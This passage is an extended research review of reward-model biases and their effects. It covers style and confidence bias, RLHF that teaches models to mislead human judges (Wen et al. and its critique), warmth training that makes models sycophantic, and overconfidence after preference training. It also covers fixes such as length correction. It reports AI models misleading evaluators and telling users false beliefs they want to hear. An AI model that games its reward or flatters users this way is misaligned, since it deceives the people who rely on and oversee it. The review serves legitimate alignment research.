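Fein and colleagues found that newer reward models have a similar bias. They compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". All five models tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

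Some penalty for hedging a correct answer is reasonable, since a plain correct answer is more useful, but the penalty is too large if it puts the correct answer below a wrong one. To test whether the penalty reflected real uncertainty, Fein and colleagues also attached labels of low, medium or high confidence. They measured the correlation between the label a reward model scored highest and whether the model had picked the right answer. The correlation was 0.35 for the best model and close to zero for the DeBERTa-based one.

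### Tests that set style against correctness

A reward model can do well on a test by relying on style if the correct answers usually look better. RewardBench has this weakness. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), its preferred answers to mathematics problems often put the final result in a box while the rejected ones don't. A reward model could choose correctly on some of these problems by looking for the box. The paper also reports that the best models' scores on RewardBench are already close to the maximum.

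*RM-Bench* (2024) separates style from correctness. It uses GPT-4o to write both a correct answer and a subtly wrong one, so that neither would stand out as the work of a stronger model. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and other formatting. The test compares every style of the correct answer with every style of the wrong one, and random guessing would score 50%.

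The table shows accuracy when the correct answer has the more elaborate style, when the styles match, and when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Wang and colleagues trained the Gemma model on a public preference dataset. The other results come from *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

| Reward model | Style favours correct answer | Styles match | Style favours wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
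| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2% | 76.5% | 47.8% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| The same, trained on more data | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The Gemma model did worse than guessing when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. Converting its accuracies to log-odds gives 1.96, 0.88 and −0.31, so correctness added about 0.9 and a more elaborate style about 1.1. This rough comparison suggests that style affected the model's scores slightly more than correctness did.

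The last two rows show that a reward model can learn to resist these cues. Both models in those rows have 8 billion parameters and did far better than the two with 70 billion, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement. The smaller models were trained on 26 million or more carefully filtered comparisons.

A reward model's ability to resist style is also different from its ability to recognise the truth. JudgeBench has 620 pairs of answers and, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), emphasises factual and logical correctness over human preference. The first of the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models chose the better answer in 80.0% of all pairs and in 76.6% of those testing knowledge. It scored 84.6% on the factual questions in *RewardBench 2* (2025), which mostly asks for the best of four answers.

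Researchers were still using RM-Bench in November 2026, when *RightDiff* (2026) reported that only 129 of the benchmark's 1,327 prompts are ordinary chat. The rest cover mathematics, programming and safety. RM-Bench therefore tests reward models more on long wrong solutions to mathematics problems than on long bad advice. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses pairs closer to everyday answers. A language model writes one version that touches on many topics without detail and another of similar length that goes deeper into one topic.

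A reward model can also score well on RM-Bench and still have biases that the benchmark doesn't test. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 86.5% on the hardest part, but followed 31% of wrong suggestions in Fein and colleagues' test. Reducing a model's preference for long answers doesn't always improve it, either. When Fein and colleagues stretched correct solutions to school mathematics problems from 171 words to 477, several newer reward models became more likely to score a shorter wrong solution above the correct one. The models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

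## Does training on such judgements make models less reliable?

Training against a slanted reward model can still make a policy more accurate, because raters prefer correct answers when they recognise them. Researchers have to test a model before and after training to find out whether it has become less reliable. They have measured how often its answers are right, how often people accept the wrong ones, and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. One of these measures can improve while another gets worse.

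### Approval rises without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small language models with RLHF and asked people to judge answers from before and after the training, without saying which were which.

In the reading task, the model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. The judges had the passage and three minutes to decide which choice was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, perhaps 3,750 words, which would take about 16 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Three to five people with no time limit had already established the correct choice.

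In the programming task, judges had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could write and run their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed every benchmark test, about 34 per problem. Ten students with Python experience judged this task, and 35 experienced readers judged the first. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using one reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about similar questions and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because judges in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

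| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Mistaken judgements, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. Approval of wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points in both reading experiments and by 18 in programming, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first reading experiment, judges were wrong more than half the time after the model was trained, although the researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection.

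The judges made more mistakes with the trained model even though they spent at least as long checking its answers. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of judges did worse with the trained model, depending on the experiment, so a few gullible people don't explain the result.

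Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Accuracy improved, and approval of wrong answers rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This is evidence that the larger rise came from the imperfect rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The programming experiment is weaker evidence about preference labels, however, because its reward came from an automatic check that only imitated human judgement. The check did correlate with the judges' verdicts almost as strongly (0.59) as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

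### Was the training realistic?

In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that serious flaws in the training could explain much of this result. They agree that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute that Wen and colleagues showed this happening in a standard RLHF pipeline.

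When they inspected the code for the reading task, they found that the reward model received the question, the two choices and the model's argument, but not the story. It could therefore reward a plausible argument but could not check it against the story.

The policy also lacked information. The code cut its input to a few hundred tokens, and Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether what was left of each story was enough to determine the answer. For 86% to 88% of examples, it wasn't. If the shortened story settled 12% of questions and the policy could only guess at the others, its accuracy could reach at most

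0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 56%

unless the wording of the choices gave some answers away. The policy had little room to become more accurate, but could still earn more reward by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the resulting policy gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

They then reran the training with the reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, this time giving both the policy and the reward model the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, which can take in much longer texts, had the policy reason before choosing an answer, and gave the reward model new instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment.

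Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but again withheld part of the story, to separate the effect of the full story from the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story explains most of the improvement. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. This doesn't fit well with their summary, in which they attribute the pattern entirely to the missing information. The choice of model or the instructions must have mattered too. Requiring accuracy to fall as reward rises is also a stricter standard than the one in the original paper, where approval rose and accuracy hardly changed.

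Chandna and colleagues put their criticisms to the original authors and published the reply with a version of the critique in December 2025. The original authors say that they built the flaws into the reward models deliberately, to imitate flawed human supervision, and that they withheld the story because a person with limited time can't check a long article for every answer. They add that shortened inputs are common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They maintain that the deception was unintended, because they never told the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so, but they accept that people can disagree about what counts as unintended.

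Their defence of the reward model is reasonable up to a point. A hired rater who spends a minute on two answers and opens no sources is in a similar position to a reward model without the story. But in the studies they cite as precedents, judges who couldn't read the whole story had other help, such as a tool that checked quotations. The original paper also didn't mention that the story was missing.

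Shortening the policy's input is harder to defend as an imitation of human supervision, because an assistant can still read a document the user has supplied even when raters are in a hurry. When a model is trained on questions it usually can't answer, becoming more persuasive is almost the only way it can improve, and most developers would try to avoid that.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the rerun doesn't show whether better training would have made people easier or harder to fool. A model that is right 72% of the time still gives wrong answers, and people might accept those more readily than before. The rerun covered only one of the three experiments. Each run took eight powerful processors about three days, which was a lot for an academic budget.

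The programming result has held up better. About a third of the problem descriptions were too long for the model's input, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-check code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted for most of the effect.

The original study did show people being fooled more often, since they had the full passage and judged real answers. It remains uncertain how often ordinary RLHF produces models that fool people this way. Chandna and colleagues distinguish training on hired annotators' judgements from training on users' feedback, where they think the incentive has already caused problems in released products. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is the obvious example.

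### A warmer tone and more mistakes

A model can also become less accurate when its developer trains it to adopt a manner people enjoy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), using five models ranging from Llama 8B to GPT-4o. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style, telling it to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. They then trained each model to imitate the rewritten replies through supervised fine-tuning.

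The researchers compared the original and warm versions on questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm versions made more errors on all four.

| Questions | Increase in errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

On average, warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 points. The article's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which must describe the worse cases. When the user also stated a false belief, the warm versions' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, but only 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

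*Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks whether Hitler escaped to Argentina and adds that he probably did. The original model answers no and explains how he died. The warm model invites the user to explore an "intriguing piece of history" and says that many people believe he escaped.

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the increase in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0.

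In the most useful check, three of the models were instead trained on the same replies rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore doesn't itself cause the damage. Telling the models to be warm, without any training, also tended to increase errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

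The definition of warmth explains part of the sycophancy, because it included "validating language" as well as empathy and informal language. The models were therefore learning from examples that validated the user. That can't be the whole explanation, because the warm versions also made more mistakes when the user had stated no belief. Some facts may also have become vaguer during the rewriting. The researchers compared 50 rewritten messages with the originals, a small share of the total.

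This study shows that training a model to have a trait people like can make it less reliable. It doesn't show that training on preference labels has this effect, because no rater in the experiment chose between a warm answer and a plain one. Evidence that raters favor warmth has to come from other work, such as the four-week trial in which people at first found friendlier versions of a chatbot more engaging.

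Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons why warmth might reduce accuracy. In human conversation, people often soften or avoid hard truths to preserve a relationship, and a model trained on human writing may have learned to associate kindness with agreement. Alternatively, raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness during the models' earlier training, and further warmth training may bring out that existing habit. All five models had been through post-training before the experiment. Repeating the experiment on versions of a model saved before and after preference training would help to tell these explanations apart.

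Even if raters push models towards warmth, the loss of reliability might differ from the one measured here. It could be smaller, because raters reject some wrong answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning on rewritten replies has no step that penalises new mistakes. It could also be larger, because a policy trained against a reward model could learn to give warm answers that score well because they agree with the user.

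### Calibration before and after post-training

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pre-training, including supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Worries about its effect on calibration go back to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI reported that post-training improved GPT-4's factuality. But *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) states that researchers first saw preference training harm calibration in GPT-4. It also found significant overconfidence in a version of Llama 3.1 8B after direct preference optimisation (DPO).

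*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent set of measurements, from testing five open models on 22,267 factual questions before and after post-training. It measures confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to each token of its answer. The table shows how many wrong answers had a confidence of at least 95%, and the expected calibration error, which is zero for perfect calibration.

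| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Confident errors, before and after | Calibration error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.3%, 41.6% | 97, 1,366 | 0.097, 0.378 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9%, 37.9% | 50, 1,768 | 0.042, 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3%, 45.6% | 38, 596 | 0.018, 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7%, 47.6% | 56, 560 | 0.017, 0.264 |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.0%, 43.4% | 104, 2,061 | 0.066, 0.371 |

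Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common. Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 points, which would raise an overconfident model's calibration error by at most about 0.1 if its confidence stayed the same. Higher confidence accounts for the rest of the increase in calibration error, usually more than half.

Huang and colleagues measured confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, which may exaggerate the change. Suppose a model gives a wrong name a probability of 40% and is almost certain of the other words in its answer. If the answer is three tokens long, its geometric mean is 0.4^(1/3), or 74%. In a sentence of 20 tokens, the same guess gets 0.4^(1/20), or 95.5%, and counts as a confident error. If the finished assistants answered in fuller sentences than the original models did, some of their confident errors may be uncertain guesses in longer sentences.

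Another test fits this possibility. Chat models normally receive a question inside a conversation template, so Huang and colleagues removed the template and gave three trained models the same bare prompts as the originals. Mistral 7B's confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864, compared with 63 before post-training. For a version of Llama 3, they fell from 637 to 108, compared with 18 before post-training. By these figures, removing the template eliminated about half of Mistral's increase and 85% of Llama's. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the overconfidence to changes in the models' weights, but the Llama result suggests that the template accounts for most of it in that model.

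The number of confident errors also varies between analyses. Qwen3 8B has 1,768 in the main results and 924 in the template test, apparently on the same questions. The evidence is much stronger for the direction of the change than for its size.

Agreement between a model's repeated answers to a question can be used as a sign of confidence, and it depends less on sentence length. This measure also became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Its AUC fell from 0.78 before post-training to 0.51 afterwards, which is almost no better than guessing. In 68% of the post-trained models' confident errors, repeated attempts gave the same false name.

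Post-training doesn't always harm calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that answer questions about images and found that calibration improved after fine-tuning more often than it got worse.

All these tests concern probabilities inside the model, which raters never see. A rater who prefers "The answer is Lima" to "I think it's Lima" is rewarding the wording, and a model could learn that wording without assigning the answer a higher probability. Hosking and colleagues tentatively found that Llama 2 Chat sounded more assertive at a given level of quality, but this finding is also about wording, so it doesn't by itself explain a rise in internal probabilities.

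### Which part of training is responsible?

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the original, one after supervised fine-tuning, and one after both fine-tuning and DPO, a form of preference training. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Including the version with only fine-tuning helps separate the effect of preference training from that of the fine-tuning before it.

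The paper attributes the difference to how each stage scores predictions. Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning use a proper loss, meaning a model gets its best expected score by assigning each continuation its true probability. If one answer follows a question 70% of the time in the training text, the best prediction for that answer is 70%. DPO rewards the model for favouring the chosen answer over the rejected one, using a loss that isn't proper.

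Huang and colleagues work out what DPO does to a single pair. Let d be the score difference that the policy implies between the chosen and the rejected answer. The loss is

−ln(1 / (1 + exp(−d)))

and its slope is −1 / (1 + exp(d)). The slope is negative for every finite d, so training always gains something by widening the gap. Split votes on a pair would limit the gap, but most pairs have only one label. The pressure does weaken quickly: at d = 5 it is about 1/75 of its strength at d = 0.

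This pressure exists no matter who supplied the label or why. The overconfident Llama model in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* appears to belong to the Tulu 3 family, whose training used GPT-4o's ratings, so its labels may not have come mainly from people. Miscalibration after DPO is therefore, by itself, poor evidence that human raters' preference for confident answers caused the problem.

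The amount of preference training also matters. When Huang and colleagues gave a post-trained Mistral model more DPO, its confident errors rose from 1,615 to 1,630 after one pass through the data. After eight passes, a deliberate stress test, it made 2,409 confident errors, and its accuracy had dropped from 47.6% to 43.8%. The mathematics of reward gaps also predicts larger effects from harder optimisation. But Qwen3 8B's scores didn't spread apart in the same way, so the effect isn't universal.

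Preference training can also improve calibration if the labels reward it. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) built pairs in which the preferred version's stated confidence was corrected to match the accuracy of its claims. Training on those pairs lowered the model's confidence in wrong claims and raised it in correct ones.

Huang and colleagues also followed a Llama 3.1 8B model from pre-training through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with automatic checks, and found that confident errors increased in other stages as well as in preference training. This partly conflicts with the Mistral comparison, where supervised fine-tuning did little harm. The two studies used different models and measures of confidence, and either difference could explain the disagreement. *Don't Blame The Preferences* similarly found that its models already had most of their sycophancy before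 preference training began.

Some causes of overconfidence don't involve raters. Most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a model that guesses never scores worse than one that declines. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while declining earns nothing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers who train for high scores on such tests end up rewarding confident guesses.

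The chat format also affects how confident models are. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models are overconfident when they assess their own answers, and express significantly less confidence in the same answer when it appears to come from the user. Step-by-step reasoning can also harm calibration, according to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, because the model may not know how likely each answer is before it starts working one out.

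To isolate the effect of raters' judgements, researchers would have to train two identical copies of a model in the same way but with different labels. One copy would learn from quick choices and the other from choices people made after checking the facts. Two experiments come close to this. Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on immediate and on hindsight ratings, but a language model supplied both sets of labels. Wen and colleagues compared imperfect rewards with true correctness, but their reading experiments have the flaws that Chandna and colleagues identified.

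## Ways to collect and correct better judgements

A developer who doesn't trust quick comparisons can collect better labels, rewrite the criteria for grading answers, or keep the existing labels and correct the reward. Better labels usually cost the most because they take people's time. Correcting the reward is cheaper, but it can't account for objections that no rater raised.

### Hiring experts

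Many comparisons require knowledge that ordinary raters lack. When researchers checked preference pairs for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, more than 90% of the pairs with an objectively better answer involved looking up facts, solving math or programming problems, or knowing a particular subject. Only a specialist could easily judge some of them.

Specialists are expensive. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images and text, paid experts $250 an hour. The Japanese fact-checkers took about three minutes per claim, and at that pace, checking two answers with ten claims each would cost $250 for a single preference label. *Multimodal RewardBench* also got better annotations by telling experts to concentrate on major errors and omissions, which costs much less.

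Experts also make mistakes in their own fields. In *DeepFact* (2026), PhD-level specialists checked claims in AI-written research reports. They had proposed the research questions themselves, on subjects where they had published, and knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. Even so, they were right about only 60.8% of the claims whose correct labels the researchers knew. The researchers had picked important and risky claims, so experts would probably do better on ordinary ones.

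Experts don't necessarily agree on which answer is better either. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines MultiPref, a dataset in which crowdworkers and screened experts compared the same answers. Two experts judging the same pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. Yet the experts' labels and the crowdworkers' labels produced the same ranking of a small set of AI models. Whom a developer hires can still matter, because a reward model learns from the individual labels, where the disagreement is large.

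Another approach is to make raters explain their verdicts. For *OSReward* (2026), computer science graduate students judged recordings of AI agents operating computers and wrote down their reasoning for every verdict. Three people judged each recording independently, and experienced researchers settled disagreements. The whole process took about 800 hours. The paper states that written reasons discourage snap judgements, which is plausible, but it doesn't compare verdicts with and without them. Requiring reasons for approvals as well as rejections probably helps, because in the experiment with greenhouse gas figures, people rejected fewer figures when only a rejection meant extra work.

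### Showing raters evidence without a verdict

An AI system can save raters time by finding sources, but it can also pass on its mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Their AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict.

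The AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of several human raters. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Using the human majority's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then showed different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. Everyone could also search the web themselves. On the 280 difficult sentences, seeing the search results and quoted evidence raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict, which these raters didn't see, was right. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 61.5% without help and 64.0% with the results and evidence, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

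Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did even better when the AI was right, at 84% to 86%. But when it was wrong, they did worse than raters with no help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing two opposing AI arguments made no clear difference in either case.

With several raters per sentence, evidence alone brought the combined system to 91.3%. These raters completed 14.8 sentences an hour, compared with 25.2 for unassisted raters in the first experiment. Some of the slowdown must come from the sentences, since the assisted raters saw only ones that were hard for the AI.

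The benefit disappeared in a later round with the same pool of raters. Unassisted individuals were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full output with its verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues attribute the higher unassisted accuracy to practice. But raters in that round averaged only 13.0 sentences an hour, so they may have improved partly because they took longer.

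AI-written critiques carry a similar risk. A critique points out a possible error so the rater doesn't have to find it, but a rater who can't check the claim may believe a false one. Jain and colleagues also discuss CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of AI answers. It outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

Results from a wider range of tasks are less encouraging. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on eight datasets, with tasks such as checking facts and spotting deception by an AI. In one condition, raters saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason, but were not told how confident Claude was.

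| | Panels of three raters, no help | Panels shown Claude's candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Accuracy where Claude was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |

Raters became 7.3 percentage points more accurate where Claude was right, and this gain hides a large loss of independent corrections in the overall figures. That loss matters more for training than you would guess from the average. If raters and the AI make the same mistakes, the labels will reward those mistakes, and comparing the labels with the AI's verdicts won't reveal them.

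Dividing a task into smaller questions did not prevent this. In another condition, Gemini divided each task, answered the questions it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Accuracy where Gemini was wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one dataset, Gemini had answered 96% of these smaller questions, so raters were mostly reading its answers instead of checking for themselves. Checking claim by claim may only help if people check the claims themselves.

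Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions don't establish that the help caused the losses. They also found that taking substantially longer did not consistently make raters more accurate. They suggest, among other things, recording the rater's own judgement before showing any AI advice, but they haven't tested this on these tasks.

### Marking the passages that need changing

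A rater who prefers answer A may still dislike several things in it, and an ordinary preference label records none of them. CH-Wang and colleagues had raters highlight the passages they liked and disliked in both answers, tick reasons, and then pick a winner. This took an average of 455 seconds per pair, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for picking a winner alone. Adding the same 36 seconds to a comparison that normally takes one minute would make it 60% longer.

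Raters marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages in each answer. The model that had written the answers, Llama 3.1 8B, then rewrote those passages one at a time. Each rewrite produced a new training pair, with the later version as the winner. Two answers gave about 10.4 pairs, including the original comparison, instead of the one pair that the ordinary method gives.

The researchers trained the model on different kinds of pairs, and four people compared the results on 40 new prompts. The researchers summarised the votes as Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a higher number means more wins.

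| Training pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 1383 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 1465 |
| First version and fully rewritten version | 1612 |
| Individual rewrites, limited to the same number of pairs | 1620 |
| Individual rewrites, all pairs | 1634 |

On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 169 points means winning about 73% of the time. The estimate is imprecise, since the 95% interval for the lead over ordinary comparisons runs from 4 to 247 points. The extra pairs alone added only 14 points. Most of the improvement seems to come from comparing an answer with a corrected version of itself, which gives the model more precise information about what to change.

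This doesn't show that the model became more truthful, because the people who judged the finished models were again saying which answer they preferred. Raters can only mark errors they notice, and they showed almost no agreement on which exact passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that people may leave unmarked many faults they would recognise if shown them. The researchers also tested only this one small model.

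### When comparisons beat rubrics

Written criteria could stop raters from relying on a general impression. *JudgmentBench* tests this with 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a client or revising a contract clause. Claude Opus 4.6 answered each task under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. The lawyers either scored answers against a detailed rubric or compared them in pairs.

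Comparisons came much closer to the intended order than rubric scores did. Lawyers chose the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores put it ahead 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Combining the judgements on each task into an order widened the difference. The average correlation with the intended order was then 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics, where 1 is a perfect match. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.92 minutes, compared with 4.73 for rubrics.

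But the higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. To test how much length mattered, the researchers kept the excellent answers and had Claude write longer versions of the weaker ones. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of these altered pairs. They preferred the excellent answer in 43.7% of them, down from 70.3% for the same pairs before the change.

The researchers estimate the effect of length by assuming that being longer had helped the excellent answer as much as being shorter now hurt it, and that nothing else about the comparison had changed. Length then accounts for

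(70.3 − 43.7) / 2 = 13.3 percentage points

of the original preference. That preference was 20.3 points above the 50% expected from guessing, so length explains about 66% of it. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval of roughly 44% to 94%.

Without the help of length, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent answer about 57% of the time. This is not much better than the rubrics' 54.2%, although the two figures cover different mixtures of pairs. Much of the comparisons' apparent advantage may therefore come from length. Preferring longer answers isn't necessarily a bias, because longer legal work may cover more exceptions, and the rewritten answers may have gained useful content as they grew longer.

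On about three quarters of the rubrics' individual criteria, answers from different levels received the same score. A different rubric might have separated them better. Rubrics show which criteria an answer failed, so a developer may want them even where comparisons rank answers more accurately.

### AI judges can reward agreement too

Shapira and colleagues see the bias in human preferences as a reason to base more of the reward on explicit rules or AI oversight. That works only if the rules and the AI judge don't also favour agreement. In *Whose Gold?*, all three AI judges matched the crowdworkers' majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than they matched the experts'.

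Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested what happens when the criteria for an AI judge emphasise values that sound desirable. They screened 3,602 values for signs that a judge applying them would favour sycophantic answers, and selected 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote a rubric for each value. Its instructions did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

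Each value also had a paired rubric that suppressed it by prioritising its opposite. The researchers used each rubric to train a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

After 1,000 steps, models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases, compared with 36.93% for models trained to suppress them. The difference grew steadily during training, from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000. It was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. Models trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately in 37.89% of cases, so emphasising the values added about two points.

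No human rater compared answers in this experiment, but training with an AI judge still made the model agree more. The effect was modest, and the researchers had looked for values likely to produce it. When they chose 20 values at random, emphasizing a value raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. Replacing raters with an AI judge can therefore preserve the problem, but the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens. Reading the rubric before training would have caught the social harmony example.

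### Removing the reward for length

Length correction estimates how much of an answer's success comes from its length and subtracts that part. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied it to AlpacaEval, a benchmark where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a baseline model. Like Chatbot Arena's style adjustment, their method is a regression:

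P(model preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m + φ · tanh(d) + h)))

Here m is the difference in quality between the two models, h adjusts for the difficulty of the prompt, and d is the difference in length, measured in standard deviations. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one. To get the corrected win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and leave the rest unchanged.

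Before this correction, a version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. After it, the win rates ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though a rise of that size could be due to chance. Chatbot Arena's voters also tend to choose longer answers, so closer agreement with them doesn't prove that the correction isolates quality.

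The method corrects a model's score on a benchmark, but training needs a correction for each answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several. The simplest is to divide the reward by the answer's length, but this works badly with Bradley-Terry scores because they have no fixed zero. Suppose a 10-word answer scores 2 and a 30-word answer scores 3. Dividing by length puts the short answer ahead, 0.2 to 0.1. Subtracting 4 from both scores changes no preference, but the scores become −2 and −1, and dividing by length then puts the long answer ahead.

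Another option is to fit a curve to the relationship between length and reward, then subtract it from the reward. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), this assumes that an answer's true quality doesn't depend on its length. For the question about refreezing chicken, the correction would penalize a warning about meat left on the counter as much as padding of the same length. Fein and colleagues propose the narrower goal that length should not affect the reward when answers are equally correct. But testing for that requires knowing which answers are correct.

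Some corrections seem to keep training from making answers needlessly long. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO training lengthened Qwen3-8B's average answer on the benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a method that rescales rewards to discourage unnecessary length, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the model's score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. These results don't show whether the model dropped details that some users would have wanted. *Reward Bias Substitution* also warns that correcting one bias can redirect training towards another.

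### Correcting the reward for confidence

Leng and colleagues developed two corrections for reward models that favour stated confidence. The first retrains the reward model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with random high and low confidence scores attached to copies of each. The model learns to prefer high confidence on the preferred answer and low confidence on the rejected one.

The second correction leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence from an answer, scores what remains, and compares that score with a running average of recent scores. The final reward is

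r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

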